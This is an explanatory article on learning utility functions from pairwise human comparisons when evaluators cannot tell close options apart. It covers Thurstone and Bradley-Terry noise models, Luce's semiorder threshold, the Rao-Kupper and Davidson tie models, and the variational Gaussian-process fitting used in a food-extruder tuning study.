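# Learning a utility function from pairwise human comparisons when evaluators cannot tell close options apart

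## What is learned from pairwise comparisons, and when are two options too close to tell apart?

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. In its most common form, an evaluator sees two options at a time and says which is better. An algorithm uses many such answers to estimate a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options the evaluator likes better. The estimated function can then be used to predict further answers or to find the option with the highest estimated utility, even if the evaluator has never seen it. Engineers use the method to tune equipment to human taste, and developers of large language models use a version of it to train the models on human judgements of paired replies.

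When two options are close, people often cannot say which is better. Some evaluators guess, while others answer "same" if the questionnaire lets them, or give opposite answers on different days. The estimated utility function depends on which of these the evaluator does and which the statistician assumes. Psychologists studied this problem in the nineteenth century by asking people to compare weights they lifted, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

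### Why people compare, and what the comparisons are for

Marks out of ten are hard to give consistently, even though they seem a more direct way to get the same information. Someone who gives the first dish of the day a 7 has to remember what a 7 meant when they judge the twentieth, whereas to compare two dishes they only have to consider those two.

*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) describes work at a food laboratory in Finland with operators of an extruder, a machine that turns plant-based powder into a fibrous meat substitute. The operator controls the temperature, water feed rate and screw speed, and waits five to ten minutes for a change of settings to show in the product. The operator must then weigh fibrousness, gumminess and other qualities together while monitoring the machine. Under those conditions, judging whether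 a batch is better than the last one is more manageable than giving its overall quality a number. Operators still sometimes cannot tell which batch is better, for instance when both are poor in different ways.

The algorithm uses such answers to try to recover a function u that represents the person's preferences, meaning that the person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the preferences meet two conditions. First, the person never prefers both x to y and y to x. Second, if the person does not prefer x to z and does not prefer z to y, then they do not prefer x to y. The second condition fails when the evaluator has trouble telling close options apart.

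Under this definition, only the order of the numbers matters. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 10 and 1,000, because any transformation that keeps the order also keeps the result of every comparison.

Nobody can observe u directly, so the algorithm uses a utility proxy, an estimate of u learned from the evaluator's answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) illustrate this in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* with an invented evaluator, Alice, who compares temperatures for her home. The 16 candidate temperatures, from 10 to 25 degrees Celsius, form 120 possible pairs. Alice first compares 19 pairs, none of which includes 18 degrees. The tutorial starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which here encodes the expectation that neighbouring temperatures have similar utilities. Answers about some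 temperatures therefore inform the estimates for others. After 19 answers, the proxy does not settle whether Alice prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it gives a probability close to 1 that she does, although she has not yet compared that pair.

The fitted model gives an average estimate of each option's utility and a measure of uncertainty. The recommended option is the one with the highest average. Erarslan and colleagues chose the final extruder settings this way, then produced the batch for the operator to judge.

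### Noise in the evaluator's perception

Real evaluators contradict themselves more than Alice does. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). A person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always choose the same one. Thurstone explained this by proposing that the person's perception of each specimen's excellence fluctuates around a most common value. The standard deviation of those fluctuations is the perceptual noise, σ.

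Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of the specimens that makes the fluctuations normally distributed, rather than claiming that they happen to be normal. Experiments would have to show whether one such spacing could fit all the specimens at once.

In the simplest version of the theory, his Case V, σ is the same for every option and the fluctuations of the two options are independent. The perceived difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2 σ, and the option with the higher perceived value wins:

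P(x beats y) = Φ( (u(x) − u(y)) / (√2 σ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by one σ, it is Φ(0.707), or about 76%, and if they differ by three σ, it is about 98%.

We can also use the formula in reverse to infer a utility difference from how often an evaluator picks each option. If someone picks x over y in 76 of 100 trials, the difference is roughly one σ. Because the evaluator is inconsistent, comparisons can yield distances as well as an order, even though they contain no numbers.

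In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with more convenient arithmetic. In its modern form the log-odds that one option beats another equal the difference of their utilities:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The formula has no σ because the unit of utility already accounts for it. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that assuming normal noise leads to Thurstone's formula, while assuming Gumbel noise, which is slightly skewed, leads to Bradley and Terry's. The two curves are so similar in the middle that it takes a great many answers to tell which fits better.

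The pairs an evaluator finds hardest to judge provide most of the information about the distance between options. Thurstone compared a pair on which the evaluator chooses the same option 99% of the time with one on which the split is 55 to 45. With equal numbers of trials, his formula for the standard error gives the second pair about nine times the weight of the first. Near-unanimous answers settle the order of two options but give little information about the distance between them, because a few stray answers would change the estimate a lot. Psychological scales therefore rest on comparisons that Thurstone described as "in the subliminal or barely supraliminal range", meaning below or barely above the point at which people notice a difference.

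Neither formula allows the answer "same". Thurstone's method did not allow it either, and he assumed that the sign of any perceived difference, however small, determines the answer. He conceded that this was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences, guessed that only refined experiments could isolate the effect, and ignored it.

### The just-noticeable difference

The idea of a smallest perceptible difference is older than Thurstone's theory. In the nineteenth century the German anatomist Ernst Weber asked people to compare weights and found that the increase they could just notice was roughly a constant fraction of the starting weight. If a person needs 1.2 kg to notice a difference from 1 kg, the same person needs about 36 kg to notice a difference from 30 kg. Gustav Fechner later proposed that the strength of a sensation, S, grows with the logarithm of the physical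 magnitude, R:

S = K log R

where K is a constant. Put the two together and every just-noticeable step has the same length on the scale of sensation, since log(1.2/1) equals log(36/30). That is the usual motive for giving an evaluator one threshold for the whole utility scale.

In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone pointed out that Weber's law concerns how often people confuse two stimuli, while Fechner's concerns how physical magnitude maps onto the psychological scale. Data can satisfy one law and violate the other. The same data will satisfy both if perception of every stimulus is equally noisy, but that assumption can fail, so an experimenter has to check it.

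"Just noticeable" is an ambiguous phrase because detection improves gradually as a difference grows, with no sharp line between differences people always detect and those they never do. Psychologists therefore choose a percentage and define the threshold as the difference that people judge correctly in that share of attempts, so a reported threshold is hard to interpret without its percentage. Thurstone gives 75% as the customary figure, which is midway between perfect accuracy and the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Other experimenters ask whether the person noticed any difference and set the threshold where half the answers are yes.

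In Thurstone's model, the noise determines the 75% threshold. Φ(0.674) = 0.75, so the required difference in utility is 0.674 × √2 σ, or about 0.95σ. With σ = 0.04, that is 0.038. The just-noticeable difference in this model is therefore a fixed multiple of the noise, not a separate fact about the evaluator. Thurstone said much the same when he made it contingent on observers being inconsistent.

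A pair of scales can establish which of two cylinders is heavier, but no instrument can establish which of two handwriting samples is better, so judgements of preference cannot be counted as correct or incorrect. As Thurstone noted, the proportions in his law are only proportions of similar judgements. A 75% threshold for taste therefore measures how consistently evaluators choose one option, regardless of whether it is better.

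### Luce's semiorder

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce approached the matter from economics. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive: a person who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. As Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, observed, a theory of that kind needs people to discriminate utilities perfectly, which they do not. He put the limit of discrimination into the preference relation itself. In the resulting structure, a semiorder, one option beats another only if its utility is higher by more than a fixed threshold γ:

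x beats y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + γ

If neither option clears the threshold γ, the evaluator answers "same". This threshold is the just-noticeable difference in units of utility, and the range of utility differences from −γ to +γ is the indifference band. Unlike the 75% threshold, γ does not come from noise, because an evaluator who follows Luce's rule always gives the same answer to the same question.

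Take three options, A, B and C, with utilities 0, 0.03 and 0.06, and a threshold of 0.04.

| Pair | Utility difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | same |
| B and C | 0.03 | same |
| A and C | 0.06 | C is better |

Indifference is not transitive here. If "same" meant equal utility, the first two answers would make A, B and C equal, which contradicts the third answer. An algorithm that treats "same" as "equal" therefore cannot fit all three answers, even though the evaluator has made no mistake. The answers also violate the second of the two conditions for an ordinary utility function, because C is better than A even though C is not better than B and B is not better than A.

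Strict preference, however, is transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, each utility gap is more than 0.04, so x's utility exceeds z's by more than 0.08 and x also beats z.

A familiar illustration applies the same argument to 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar and the last contains five, with each cup containing a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. No drinker can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker answering honestly would say "same" for all 400 neighbouring pairs. Yet someone who likes coffee only slightly sweet would easily prefer the first cup to the last.

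Benavoli and Azzimonti also give Alice a threshold. They set it at 0.025 and ask her the same 19 questions again. Seventeen of her answers don't change. In the other two comparisons, 15 degrees against 19 and 19 against 21, she had preferred 19 degrees, and she now answers "no noticeable difference".

With a threshold, the size of a utility difference relative to γ also matters, whereas without one only its sign does. If we multiply the utilities of A, B and C by ten, to 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and leave γ at 0.04, their order stays the same but the evaluator can now tell every pair apart. Multiplying γ by ten as well restores the original answers.

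The answers still determine the utilities only approximately. An answer of "same" for A and B means that their utilities differ by at most 0.04, but it leaves their order open. Comparisons with a third option can sometimes settle the order. For example, if C beats A but not B, then B must be better than A.

### Why a model may need both noise and a threshold

Suppose two evaluators each compare A and B a hundred times, with the utilities still 0 and 0.03. The first has noise of σ = 0.04, the value Erarslan and colleagues fix in their model, and no threshold. By Thurstone's formula, this person chooses B about 70 times and A about 30 times, and never answers "same" because two continuously varying perceptions are practically never equal. The second has a threshold of 0.04 and no noise, and answers "same" every time. If they compare A and C a hundred times, the first picks C about 86 times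 and the second picks it every time.

Noise makes a person's answers to a repeated question vary, while a threshold leads the person to answer "same" when two options are too close to tell apart. Benavoli and Azzimonti treat these as distinct reasons why someone's stated preferences may look irrational.

A threshold is harder to distinguish from noise in a forced choice, a comparison in which "same" is not an allowed answer. An evaluator who cannot tell A from B must still name one of them and will sometimes name the wrong one, much as if the answers were noisy. Benavoli and Azzimonti model such answers with a normal curve very like Thurstone's, and remark that its σ plays a similar role to Luce's threshold. If the data contain only forced choices, there is a reasonable case for leaving out the separate threshold γ, because the answers give little information about it.

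Once evaluators may answer "same", neither noise nor a threshold is enough by itself. A model with only noise gives that answer a probability of zero. A model with only a threshold cannot account for inconsistent answers. If an evaluator compares the same two options twice and says "same" on Monday and "B" on Tuesday, the difference in utility must be at most γ and also greater than γ. No utility function satisfies both, so the model assigns the data a probability of zero. The threshold is also implausibly sharp, because with γ = 0.04 evaluators would never notice a difference of 0.0399 and would always notice one of 0.0401.

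Erarslan and colleagues combine the two by adding noise to each option's utility and then comparing the noisy difference with γ. This lets an evaluator answer "same" for a pair on one occasion and state a preference on the next, which is closer to how people behave. But "same" may not always mean that the difference was too small to notice. The extruder operator comparing two batches that are bad in different ways may see the differences clearly and still answer "same".

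### Regret and ordinal accuracy

A proxy can be wrong in more than one way, and the two measures used most here can disagree. Inference regret is the true utility of the best option minus the true utility of the option the learned model recommends. Ordinal accuracy is the share of random pairs that the proxy puts in the right order, which would be about 50% for guessing. Erarslan and colleagues ignore the threshold when computing ordinal accuracy, so a proxy scores 100% only if it also correctly orders the pairs the evaluator cannot tell apart.

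The three options from before show how regret and ordinal accuracy can disagree. Suppose one proxy ranks them B, C, A from best to worst. Its recommendation is B, so its regret is 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.03, and it orders two of the three pairs correctly, for an ordinal accuracy of 67%. A second proxy ranks them C, A, B. It has the same ordinal accuracy, but its recommendation is C, so its regret is zero. The second proxy is as good as a perfect one for someone who only wants good extruder settings, but someone who wants to predict the evaluator's answer to any pair has no reason to favour either proxy.

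Regret is measured in units of utility, so a regret of 0.03 may be negligible on one scale and serious on another, while ordinal accuracy does not depend on the scale. A related measure, simple regret, uses the best option tried so far instead of the recommended one. Erarslan and colleagues prefer inference regret as their main measure because a user can get the recommendation from the fitted model but would need the true utilities to find the best option tried.

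Computing any of these measures requires the true utility function, so researchers can report them only for simulated evaluators, whose utility function they chose themselves. The three extruder operators had no known utility function, so Erarslan and colleagues asked instead whether each operator was satisfied with the final batch and whether the operator could find better settings by hand. This test can also miss regret smaller than the evaluator's threshold. For example, an evaluator with γ = 0.04 and no noise, shown B and C side by side, would answer "same" and not notice the regret of 0.03.

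## How is an indifference band written into a model of human answers?

When evaluators may answer "same", a statistical model has to give the probabilities that an evaluator calls x better than y, calls x worse, or answers "same". Let Δ = u(x) − u(y) be the true utility difference. Most work on ties uses Thurstone's model with an indifference band, the Rao-Kupper model, or the Davidson model. All three make ties most common when Δ = 0. They differ in how they explain ties and in how reliable a stated preference is when the evaluator could have answered "same".

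### Adding noise to Luce's rule

Luce's rule is deterministic. The evaluator answers "better" if Δ > γ, "worse" if Δ < −γ, and "same" otherwise. Benavoli and Azzimonti turn this rule into a likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under a given utility function. This likelihood is 1 if the function is consistent with every answer and 0 otherwise.

Thurstone's noise makes the rule more forgiving. The evaluator now applies it to the perceived difference, which is Δ plus a normally distributed error of standard deviation √2 σ. They call x better when Δ + error > γ, which means the error must exceed γ − Δ. Since the normal curve is symmetric, the probability of that is Φ((Δ − γ)/(√2 σ)). The same reasoning with the signs reversed gives the probability of "worse", and "same" takes what is left:

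P(x better) = Φ( (Δ − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(x worse) = Φ( (−Δ − γ) / (√2 σ) )

P(same) = 1 − P(x better) − P(x worse)

If γ is zero, ties disappear and the first line is Thurstone's original formula. If σ shrinks towards zero, the probabilities approach Luce's zeros and ones. With γ = σ = 0.04, they are:

| Δ | x better | same | x worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
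| 0.08 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| 0.12 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |

Evaluators answer "same" for equal options only about half the time, because noise alone often pushes the perceived difference past the threshold. At Δ = 0.08, twice the threshold, more than a fifth of the answers are still "same". The share of "same" answers therefore falls gradually as Δ grows, even though the evaluator applies a sharp threshold to the perceived difference.

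When the true difference equals the threshold γ, as in the row for Δ = 0.04, the evaluator calls the better option better exactly half the time, whatever the value of σ. Without a band, the evaluator in this row would pick the better option 76% of the time and the worse one 24%. With the band, they pick the worse option only 8% of the time, and 86% of their stated preferences are correct.

The model dates from the 1950s. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, has the judge declare a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t. It criticises methods that forbid ties for assuming in effect that "all differences, however small, are perceptible to the judge", an assumption Thurstone had made with some reluctance. Erarslan and colleagues use the same three probabilities in their extruder model.

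These formulas give the probability of a single answer. For a set of answers, Erarslan and colleagues multiply the individual probabilities, which is correct if the evaluator's errors are independent across comparisons. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that this fails when the evaluator forms one impression of x and uses it against both y and z. Suppose all three options are equally good and there is no band. If the evaluator forms a new impression of x each time, x beats both of the others with probability 1/4. If the evaluator keeps the same impression, the probability is 1/3, because an impression that overrates x helps it in both comparisons. The extruder operators compared most batches with both the batch before and the batch after, so a mistaken impression could have affected two answers.

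### The Rao-Kupper model

In 1967, Rao and Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), they reasoned that some judges "may not be able to express any real preference" because their senses are not sharp enough, so the model needs a "threshold of sensory perception". A judge declares a tie when the difference between two options is below that threshold.

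The derivation follows the same steps as before, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Rao and Kupper's parameter θ is the exponential of the threshold, so the threshold itself is log θ. The evaluator calls x better when the perceived difference exceeds log θ, which shifts the Bradley-Terry curve to the right by that amount:

P(x better) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(−Δ))

P(x worse) = 1 / (1 + θ exp(Δ))

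P(same) = (θ² − 1) × P(x better) × P(x worse)

The last line is one minus the other two, rearranged. θ cannot be less than 1, because the probability of a tie would then be negative. At θ = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

For equal options, the formulas give a tie probability of (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). Chen and colleagues assume that equal options tie half the time, so they set θ = 3. They chose that rate as a convention and did not estimate it from people's answers.

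Robot-learning researchers use the same model. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues let a person compare two robot movements and answer "About Equal" if neither seems better. Their formulas use a "minimum perceivable difference" δ and are the same as Rao and Kupper's with θ = exp(δ). They took the idea from Krishnan's *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models* (1977), which added a minimum perceivable difference to the two-option choice model that economists used. *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice* later extended Krishnan's model to more than two options.

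Bıyık and colleagues set δ = 1 in their simulations, so two equally good movements tie about 46% of the time. Participants in their user studies made forced choices, so δ = 1 describes only the simulated people.

### The Davidson model and Luce's choice axiom

Luce proposed two theories of imperfect discrimination, one in 1956 and one in 1959. According to *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018), the 1956 theory led to the economic literature on just-noticeable differences, while the 1959 theory became the foundation for the study of discrete choice. Rao and Kupper's threshold is similar in idea to the 1956 theory. Roger Davidson built his 1970 model on the 1959 theory.

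The 1959 theory gives every option a strength, λ = exp(u). Its central assumption, the choice axiom, implies that people choose each option from a set with a probability equal to its share of the set's total strength. If x has strength 2, y has 1 and z has 1, people choose x from the three half the time. The odds of x against y are therefore 2 to 1 whether or not z is available. With only two options, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

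Davidson wanted to allow ties without disturbing those odds. He imposed two requirements:

P(x better) / P(x worse) = exp(Δ)

P(same) = 2ν × √( P(x better) × P(x worse) )

The first keeps the ratio of the win probabilities equal to the ratio of the strengths. The second makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and ν sets how common ties are. Since the three probabilities must add up to one, the two requirements determine all of them:

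P(x better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ) + 2ν exp(−Δ/2))

Let p be the probability that an evaluator judges x better than y, and let Δ be the utility of x minus the utility of y. The probability of a tie is then 2ν exp(−Δ/2) p, where a larger ν makes ties more likely, and the probability that x is judged worse is exp(−Δ) p. Equal options tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), which is one half at ν = 1.

This derivation makes no assumptions about perception. Davidson's model has no threshold, and ν measures only a general tendency to answer "same". At ν = 1, a "same" answer resembles indecision more than a failure to notice a small difference, because the formulas match those for an evaluator who makes two independent Bradley-Terry judgements, each based on half the utility difference, and answers "same" whenever the two disagree.

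The models give these probabilities at Δ = 1:

| Model | x better | same | x worse | Share of stated preferences that favour x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 | 73% |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 81% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 73% |

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists the agreement between the first and last rows among the model's main attractions: with ties set aside, the remaining answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In the Rao-Kupper model, the odds among the remaining answers are 4.35 to 1, whereas the ratio of strengths is 2.72 to 1.

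Redefining the strengths does not make the Rao-Kupper model satisfy the axiom. Under the axiom, odds multiply along a chain, so if the odds are r for C against B and r for B against A, they must be r² for C against A. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With θ = 3, the Rao-Kupper odds for each neighbouring pair are 4.35, so the odds for C against A should be 18.9. The model gives 16.5, so no set of strengths can fit all three pairs. Thurstone's model with a band also violates the axiom.

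Whether that is a defect depends on how people use the answer "same". In a threshold model, the closest calls become ties, so the remaining preferences are more reliable than forced choices would be, and this effect grows as the band widens. In Davidson's model, allowing ties makes the remaining preferences no more reliable. The threshold model seems more plausible for someone who answers "same" because they are unsure. An experimenter could test it by giving the same evaluators the same pairs with and without a tie option, and checking whether their stated preferences are more consistent when ties are allowed.

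Firth and colleagues also note that the estimates in Davidson's model depend on the answers only through the total number of ties and each option's score, where a win counts as one and a tie as a half. If an evaluator compares every pair the same number of times, the fitted utilities rank the options by score, whatever the value of ν.

### How different are the models in practice?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models are closer than their rows make them look, because a utility difference of 1 means something slightly different in each. Multiplying Davidson's utilities by 1.47 makes the odds match Rao and Kupper's 4.35, and his probabilities become 0.457, 0.438 and 0.105. It would take thousands of answers to tell these from Rao and Kupper's 0.475, 0.415 and 0.109.

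The models' tie probabilities differ more for options that are far apart. At a difference of 4 on the Rao-Kupper scale, the Rao-Kupper model gives a tie probability of about 5%. Davidson's model gives about 10%, even after the same stretching, because its tie probability falls more slowly as Δ grows. Frequent ties between options of very different quality would therefore be evidence against a perceptual threshold and in favour of something like Davidson's model.

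In 1958, thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, on a seven-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other, with "no preference" in the middle. Of their 300 answers, 43 were "no preference". Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted models that extend the threshold idea to such a scale. They have three thresholds on each side of zero instead of one, to separate mild, moderate and strong preferences. With only three possible answers, the normal version is Thurstone's model with a band, and the logistic version is the Rao-Kupper model.

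Agresti also fitted a model that treats each pair of neighbouring answers as a separate two-way choice. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) notes that this is Davidson's model when there are three answers. The misfit score was 48.2 for the neighbouring-answer model, 49.8 for the logistic thresholds and 54.8 for the normal thresholds, and a correct model would be expected to score around 53. All three fit well, so the ribbon data give little reason to prefer one.

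The fitted normal model also gives a realistic example of a band. Its thresholds for "no preference" were −0.22 and +0.22 standard deviations of the perceived difference, so two equally good ribbons would tie about 17% of the time. The best and worst ribbons were 1.10 standard deviations apart. The model predicts about 3 ties in 30 comparisons of that pair, and the secretaries gave 3.

Agresti warns that the usual tests assume independent answers, which these may not be, because the same 30 people rated every pair. The fitted thresholds are also the same for all 30 people. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* argues that thresholds may vary at random, differ from person to person and depend on the conditions of the choice. Its model estimates a distribution of thresholds instead of a single value. Estimating that distribution requires a survey that lets people say they are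 indifferent.

### Converting a tie rate into a threshold

Since γ, θ and ν have different meanings, the easiest way to compare them is by how often each makes equal options tie. In Thurstone's model with a band, that probability is 2Φ(γ/(√2 σ)) − 1. Together with the two expressions given earlier, this yields:

| Tie rate for equal options | γ/σ | θ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
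| 20% | 0.36 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.81 | 9 | 4 |

The 0.95 in the third row matches the usual 75% threshold from psychophysics, because if half of all errors fall between −γ and γ, then by symmetry three quarters fall below γ.

A reader who takes a value of ν from another source should check its convention. Firth and colleagues write δ where Chen and colleagues write 2ν, so equal options tie a third of the time when δ is 1 and half the time when ν is 1.

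The tie rate in a set of real answers is usually lower than the rate for equal options, because most pairs are not equal. Someone who sees 20% ties in a dataset and reads γ/σ = 0.36 from the table will therefore underestimate the band. The tie rate also depends on which pairs the evaluator sees. Erarslan and colleagues simulated evaluators with the same threshold, γ = 0.04, using seven test functions as the evaluators' utilities. The expected share of ties among random pairs ranged from 10% to 34%, depending on the function.

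### Why answers reveal only ratios

Suppose an evaluator compares one pair many times and calls x better in 50% of the answers, worse in 8%, and "same" in the rest. We can solve Thurstone's formulas for Δ and γ. The 50% means that (Δ − γ)/(√2 σ) = 0, so Δ = γ. The 8% means that (−Δ − γ)/(√2 σ) is about −1.41, so Δ + γ is about 2σ. Δ and γ are therefore both about σ.

The answers fix Δ/σ and γ/σ at about 1, but σ could be 0.04, 0.4 or 40. More comparisons do not help, because σ appears in the formulas only as a divisor, and each new pair provides only another value of Δ/σ and another check on γ/σ. If we multiply every utility, the threshold and the noise by ten, every probability stays the same. Adding a constant to every utility also changes nothing, since the formulas use only differences.

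Researchers therefore have to choose a unit. In their noiseless model, Benavoli and Azzimonti divide utilities by the threshold, so that a difference of 1 is the smallest the evaluator can notice. In their model with only noise, they divide by σ. The logistic models have a fixed amount of noise built into the formula. The choice of unit affects the scores of Agresti's ribbons, the best of which scores 0.494 in the normal model and 0.887 in the logistic one. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the normal model and about 1.8 in the logistic one, and dividing 0.887 by 1.8 gives 0.49.

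Erarslan and colleagues fix σ at 0.04, which is enough to set the unit of utility. They also fix the typical size of utility differences in the Gaussian process prior, and so assume how large those differences are compared with the noise. The exact value of σ seems to matter little for finding good options, since results on their seven test functions were similar for values from 0.01 to 0.16.

The choice of unit affects how we should read a learned threshold. The estimated γ was 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 for the three extruder operators. With σ fixed at 0.04, the ratios of γ to σ are 0.5, 1 and 1.25, which give tie rates of about 28%, 52% and 62% for equally good batches. An operator with the same threshold as a colleague but twice as much noise would also get a learned γ half as large, so the γ of 0.02 may reflect noisier answers rather than a sharper palate. Each operator answered "same" only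 two to four times, so even the ratios are rough.

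## How are the utility function and the band fitted together?

The formulas for "better", "same" and "worse" assume that the utilities and γ are known. Fitting estimates them from the evaluator's answers. Ties make this difficult because each one could mean that the evaluator's band is wide or that the two options really are almost equally good. Erarslan and colleagues estimate the utility function and the band at the same time, and their method for the extruder shows how to decide between the two explanations.

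### The prior on the utility function

Their Gaussian process prior needs a kernel, a formula for how closely the utilities of two settings are related before the operator has answered anything. Theirs depends on how far apart the settings are:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² × exp( −½ Σ (x_d − x′_d)² / ℓ_d² )

The sum runs over temperature, water feed and screw speed, each with its own length-scale ℓ_d. If two settings differ only in temperature, their utilities have a correlation of 0.61 at one length-scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. A long length-scale for screw speed would mean that the operator's utility hardly changes with screw speed. The output scale σ_f² is the prior variance of the utility at any one setting.

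The method learns the length-scales, the average level of the utility and γ. It fixes the noise σ at 0.04, which sets the unit, and the output scale at 10, a generous assumption about how spread out the utilities are. The prior standard deviation of a single utility is √10, or about 3.2, 79 times the noise. For two settings too far apart to be correlated, the difference in utility has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so with γ = 0.04, fewer than 1% of such comparisons would be ties under the prior. For settings only a hundredth of a length-scale apart, about 46% would be ties.

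Each operator compared 30 batches in sequence, giving 29 answers, of which two to four (7% to 14%) were ties. That is far more than expected under the prior for unrelated settings. The extra ties can be fitted by widening the band or by increasing the length-scales, which flattens the function and brings the compared settings closer in utility. The learned γ never exceeded 0.05, so the fitted utilities of the tied batches must be much closer together than expected under the prior for unrelated settings.

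For the extruder, Erarslan and colleagues also put a weak prior on each length-scale, an exponential distribution with a mean of 20. They did not use this prior in their simulations.

### From answers to a posterior

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution over utility functions given the operators' answers. If operators gave numerical scores with normal errors, the posterior would be another Gaussian process with an exact formula. With three-way answers, the posterior has no such formula, so Erarslan and colleagues look for the multivariate normal distribution q, over the utilities of the settings tried so far, that is closest to the true posterior. With 30 settings, q has 30 means and 465 variances and covariances.

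The fit adjusts these numbers to maximize the evidence lower bound:

ELBO = average of log P(answers | u) over q − KL(q, prior)

The first term is higher when utilities drawn from q make the operator's answers likely. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior and constrains the 495 numbers that 29 answers could not determine alone. The bound cannot exceed the log of the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the answers averaged over every function in the prior. Adjusting q brings the bound closer to this limit. Adjusting γ and the length-scales at the same time favours values that give the answers a high marginal likelihood.

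The computer draws 50 sets of utilities from q, calculates the bound, and adjusts all the quantities slightly to increase it. It does this 2,000 times and keeps the best values it found. The fit starts again after each new answer, so γ can change from one batch to the next.

The program adds 0.00001 to each probability before taking its logarithm, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This also keeps the log-probability of any one answer from falling below about −11.5, which stops a single mistaken answer from dominating the fit. For example, suppose the operator prefers x, but a sampled function puts y ahead by 0.5. With σ = 0.04 and no band, the log-probability of that answer would be about −42 without the added constant.

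Unlike a normal distribution, the true posterior usually isn't symmetric. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that preference answers skew it, and recommend sampling from the posterior instead, which is more accurate. They discuss forced choices, but an answer of "better" is just as one-sided in a model with a band. The fit also returns γ as a single number, so predictions don't account for uncertainty in the band's width, even when it was estimated from few ties.

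Nguyen, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization*, had already learned a threshold by maximizing the same kind of bound. Their evaluator picks the best of several options, and the noise is Gumbel instead of normal. An option wins if its perceived utility is at least δ above that of every rival:

P(x wins) = exp(u(x)) / ( exp(u(x)) + Σ exp(u(x′) + δ) )

Here the sum runs over the rivals, and the remaining probability is assigned to a tie. With two options this is the Rao-Kupper model. Larger sets produce more ties. If δ = 1, two equal options tie 46% of the time, while three have no clear winner 53% of the time. The method allows ties only when the evaluator is asked for a single favourite. The authors could not find a similarly simple formula for longer rankings, because ties are not transitive, and they left the problem for later.

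Nguyen and colleagues fix the prior mean at zero, since adding a constant to every utility does not change any answer. They learn the prior variance, which Erarslan and colleagues fix. They can learn it because the Gumbel noise has a fixed scale, which sets the unit of utility. Learning the variance avoids assuming how spread out the utilities are, but it means estimating one more quantity from the same few answers.

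### Answers as constraints

If the evaluator makes no random errors, any utility function that contradicts an answer can be ruled out. Benavoli and Azzimonti's noiseless model measures utility in units of the threshold, so "better" means that the chosen option's utility is higher by more than 1, and "same" means that the two utilities differ by at most 1. The posterior is the Gaussian process prior restricted to the functions that satisfy all of these conditions.

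In the earlier example of a semiorder, the evaluator answers that A is the same as B, B is the same as C, and C is better than A. The utility gaps from A to B and from B to C are each at most one threshold, but they sum to more than one. Neither gap can be zero or negative, because the other would then have to exceed one threshold. So B lies strictly between A and C, and C is between one and two thresholds above A. These answers determine the full order of the three options, although the evaluator could tell only one pair apart.

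With more options, the allowed region is too complicated to describe by hand, so the tutorial samples from it. The sampler starts from a set of utilities that satisfies all the constraints and draws another set from the prior. It then traces an ellipse through the two, calculates which parts satisfy the constraints, and picks a random point on those parts. Every draw is usable because it lies in the allowed region.

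In the example of Alice's room temperatures, the threshold model needed only 19 answers to give a high probability that she prefers 20 degrees to 18. With the same number of answers, the model without a threshold left this uncertain. The threshold probably helped because each answer then limits the gap in utility between two temperatures, with a preference setting a minimum and a tie setting a maximum. It was still unclear after 19 answers whether Alice could tell 13 degrees from 18, but after 40 the threshold model gave a high probability that she could not.

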